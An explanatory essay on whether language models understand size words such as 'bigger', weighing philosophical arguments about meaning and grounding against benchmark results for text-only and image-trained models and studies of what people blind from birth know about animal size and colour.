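The octopus could still learn about size. It could work out from "I keep the nails in a coconut shell" and "I carried the coconuts up in the basket" that a basket is bigger than a coconut and a coconut is bigger than a nail, without knowing what any of the three is. Bender and Koller accept that models learn this sort of thing, and call it a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning. Correct size comparisons therefore don't refute their argument, which gives no reason to expect models to get the order wrong.

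A second thought experiment is closer to the case of size. A model trains on English text and, separately, on a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. Bender and Koller think it could not answer a question about a photograph. That is not certain, because the words and the pictures might be structured alike, and a learner could try to match the two structures. Programs had already learned to translate between languages from separate texts, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller admit that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They say the alternative is that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

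### Meaning as a place among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that Bender and Koller assume without showing that reference, the link between a word and a thing, is the key to meaning. The word "justice", for example, has no object to point to. Nobody has seen an "aphid-sized accordion", yet readers understand the phrase well enough to know that nobody could play one. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house, because its relation to payment, letters and delivery is what makes it a stamp.

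Conceptual role theory holds that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts, and that reference is an optional part of this role. People use their own concepts when they write, so the text a model is trained on carries traces of those relations. Researchers can find out whether the model has recovered them only by examining how its internal states relate to one another.

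"Bigger than" suits this theory unusually well. Much of its role is logical, since it is asymmetric and transitive and has "smaller than" as its converse. The rest of its role lies in its connections to words such as "fit", "contain" and "carry". An octopus that swapped "bigger" and "smaller" would still have a consistent order, but other facts in the text would expose the mistake, such as that one basket often holds several coconuts and never the reverse.

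*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual role theories traditionally require sensitivity to inferences, so similar embeddings for related words are not enough. By that standard, RoBERTa-Large lacked part of the role of "larger" despite its good score, because it called a house larger than an airplane and an airplane larger than a house.

Some philosophers reject the reply. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even "and" has no meaning when a model produces it, although a few rules of inference seem to capture its role fully. If that is right, no amount of correct reasoning about size could give a model's "bigger" a meaning. The dispute is then about what meaning is, so further tests of what models can do will not settle it.

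*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different reply, by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and a model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to things in the same way. This could explain how a model's word "whale" refers to whales, but not how the model would know their size. Researchers remain divided. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

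### What pictures added in 2022

If text-only models make mistakes about size because they lack visual training, training on images should help. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, compared BERT with Oscar, a BERT-based model also trained on captioned images. They asked both models about typical objects using words alone.

For size, they sorted nouns into five groups, from tiny (a pill) to huge (a mountain). They then gave the models sentences such as "X is larger than ___" and checked how well each model's highest- and lowest-ranked words matched the groups.

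| Property | BERT, text only | Oscar, text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 47.4% | 67.9% |
| Material | 45.2% | 66.2% |
| Shape | 76.1% | 81.3% |
| Size, "larger than" | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| Size, "smaller than" | 67.1% | 67.7% |

The first three rows give accuracy after Zhang and colleagues tuned the prompts on examples. Tuning made the size scores worse, so the last two rows show results without it. Images helped a lot with colour and material but made almost no difference to size.

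Reporting bias is one likely reason, because it distorts colours more than sizes. In Wikipedia, the colour that appears most often with "penguin" is blue, because of the species called the blue penguin. Text still conveys sizes through implicit comparisons, so images have less to add. Size is also hard to judge from photographs, since a mouse can fill the frame as completely as an elephant.

Some of the gain on colour came from the text of the captions. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of BERT on the captions without the images, and it matched people's judgments of colour better than ordinary BERT did, though not as well as Oscar. People who write captions evidently mention colours that other writers leave out.

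Another study from the same year got a more favourable result for images. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), Liu and colleagues tested models on the relative sizes of objects and on the positions of people and objects during various actions. Models that generate images had learned spatial relationships more accurately than the other models. Perhaps this is because drawing two objects in one scene requires giving each a size.

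### Matched pairs of newer models

A fair test of the effect of training on images needs two models that differ in little else. Yang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of written questions about the senses included four text-only models and versions of them that developers had trained further on images. The last two columns show the change in percentage points.

| Text-only model | Its score | Image-trained version | Change on visual questions | Change on other questions |
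|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | 41.64% | +2.65 | +5.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | 45.64% | +4.50 | −1.88 |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | 51.00% | +1.85 | +1.12 |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.32% | 63.89% | +1.70 | +1.25 |

The average gain was 2.32 points, which is small compared with the gap between the best of the 30 models (69.04%) and people (86%). Qwen-Max, a text-only model, scored highest on the visual questions, at 61.05%. One pair is slightly mismatched because the image-trained Qwen2-7B was trained to follow instructions and its partner was not. Using the instruction-trained version of the partner, which scored 47.82%, would raise the average gain to about 2.7 points.

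The largest gain in the last two columns is Vicuna's on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, where pictures should matter least. Extra training of any kind might explain it. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) warns of this problem in three other matched pairs. Its image-trained models had processed between 225 billion and 1.4 trillion more tokens than their partners, including some plain text, so a difference within a pair could come from the images or from more training.

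Image training can also make a model worse at answering from words alone, which would hide what it learned from pictures. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that the image-trained LLaVA consistently did worse than Vicuna, the language model it is built on, on written questions about science and general knowledge. *A failure of Imagination* (October 2026) reports that image-trained models fail to use their visual representations for text, although training a model on its own outputs can help.

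All 30 models have since been superseded, and the newer comparisons, like Yang and colleagues' benchmark, don't report separate scores for object size.

A better-controlled experiment would train two models from scratch on the same text and give only one of them visual information. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) does this on a small scale. One model began with word embeddings derived from pictures, and both then trained only on text. The visual start still affected the embeddings at the end of training, and it improved scores on a test of what properties objects have. A further experiment was meant to show that the visual information caused such gains, but it was uninformative because some of the words were more frequent than others.

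### What people blind from birth know about animals

Philosophers asked what people can learn without sight long before language models existed. John Locke argued that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. A blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might think yellow was a texture.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people of similar age and education. Each person ranked 13 animals by size (the amount of space they take up) and 15 by height. They also sorted 30 animals into groups by shape, skin texture and colour. The cards showed only the animals' names, in Braille or print, so the sighted people also had to answer from memory.

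Kim and colleagues found that the average rankings of the blind and sighted groups were nearly identical, but individual rankings differed more. They counted how many animals each person put in exactly the same position as a separate group of sighted people had online. For size, sighted participants matched an average of 81% of positions and blind participants 50%. For height, the averages were 62% and 30%.

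These percentages look low partly because the measure is strict. Moving one animal five places also shifts the five animals it passes, so only 7 of the 13 positions still match (54%), although 73 of the 78 pairs are still in the same order (94%). Guessing would match one position on average. The 50% for blind people therefore cannot be compared with a language model's score on pairs of objects.

Blind and sighted people agreed on how to rank animals of very different sizes. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, and 15 of the 20 blind people and 19 of the 20 sighted people ranked elephants above rhinos. Only the sighted people consistently ranked bears above cows. It isn't clear that sight helped here, since a typical dairy cow weighs more than most bears. The study measured agreement with sighted opinion, which can be wrong.

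Shape and texture gave similar results to size, but colour did not. The correlation between the two groups' sortings was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made piles of white animals, pink animals and so on, while blind people's piles followed no such pattern.

### Descriptions or inference?

Colour was also the easiest property to describe. Sighted people named their colour piles in a word or two but needed long, varied descriptions for shape. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Half of the blind participants said hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, but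 most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird.

This argument assumes that people mention the colours they could easily describe. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, checked 750 million words of film and television subtitles. For 23 of the 30 animals, the colour mentioned most often was not the usual one. For example, "white elephant" was more common than "gray elephant". Blind people may therefore have learned from descriptions that misled them. Ostarek and colleagues add that people must learn what kind of animal something is somehow, and probably do so from language too.

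Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, showed that word embeddings partly reproduce blind and sighted people's judgments of shape, texture and colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* that the two groups agreed more with each other than with the embeddings on every property. The embeddings also produced errors that no person made, such as goldfish with feathers. These simple models could not infer from "goldfish are fish" that "goldfish have scales". A larger model might make that inference, which would reconcile the two explanations.

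In a later study, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. On average, a sighted person's estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and a blind person's estimates correlated with that group's at 0.59. The correlation with GPT-4's estimates averaged 0.50 for both blind and sighted people. Both groups and GPT-4 gave higher estimates for things like fairy-tale books than for things like instruction manuals. Blind people often explained their answers by the object's purpose, saying for example that bright colours catch a child's attention.

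Hauptman and colleagues describe the version of GPT-4 they used as trained only on text. That is uncertain, because OpenAI introduced GPT-4 as a model that could also take images as input. Either way, the blind people's answers can't have come from seeing the objects, so language must contain a good deal of information even about colour.

### Touch, movement and conversation

Even if blind people can learn sizes from language, it doesn't follow that a text-only model can, because blind people also have physical experience of size. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* separates properties such as colour, which people can learn only through sight, from those such as size and shape, which they can also learn through touch and movement. A blind person who has never touched an elephant has still stroked dogs, climbed stairs and walked the length of a room.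 When they hear that an elephant is about three metres tall, they can compare that height with their own.

The differences between blind and sighted people fit this account. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people gestured less often than sighted people to represent animals and objects too large to handle, but just as often to represent objects that people pick up and use.

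Blind people also learn language with other people, whom they can ask what a word means, while a model in training only predicts text that others have already written. Bender and Koller consider interaction with other people essential to learning a language. They cite evidence that children learn little of a foreign language from television, and that toddlers learn the name of an object from someone who is paying attention to it with them but not from a voice behind a screen.

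People blind from birth are therefore evidence that people can learn the rough order of animals by size without sight. They are weaker evidence that text alone is enough. They are also not a counterexample to Bender and Koller, whose objection is to learning without any connection to the world, because touch is such a connection.

### Three claims about a size word

The claim that a model "knows what 'bigger' means" could be about order, magnitudes or experience. The evidence supports the claim about order for familiar things of very different sizes. Text-only models such as RoBERTa and T5 learned much of this order, and adding images to BERT hardly changed the result.

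A stronger claim is that the model knows what a metre or a kilogram is like. A person, sighted or blind, can show this knowledge by holding their hands a metre apart, or by lifting a bag and guessing its weight. A text-only model has no hands, so it can't be tested this way. Writing that a door is two metres tall doesn't show the knowledge, since a model can learn that sentence as it learns any other.

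But a model trained only on text may not be missing much. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which language models needed only a few grounded examples to match their concepts to the real ones. Length might need even fewer. If a model has learned from text that a door is twice as tall as a person's waist and that a bus is as long as six doors are high, one metre-long rod would in principle give it the scale for everything else.

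But models do not automatically learn this link from training on images. *Benchmarking Attribute Discrimination in Infant-Scale Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could match size words to pictures. All did only modestly better than chance, including a model trained on what an infant sees, although models of that kind were good at telling sizes apart by sight.

The last claim is that the model understands "bigger" in a sense that involves experience. Neither these tests nor a model's own reports are evidence for or against it. When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 why it had given an instruction manual a certain number of colours, its explanation began "Most I've seen". Sighted people gave the same kind of reason, but they had seen such manuals.

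Bender and Koller's definition of understanding does not mention experience, so a robot that reliably fetched the bigger box might satisfy it without feeling anything. Piantadosi and Hill think that acting and perceiving as people do may produce the richest understanding, but they think this adds to meaning that is already there. Anyone who thinks experience is necessary still has to say which kind. Sight can't be necessary, because a person blind from birth who has held a brick and a pebble understands "bigger" as well as anyone.
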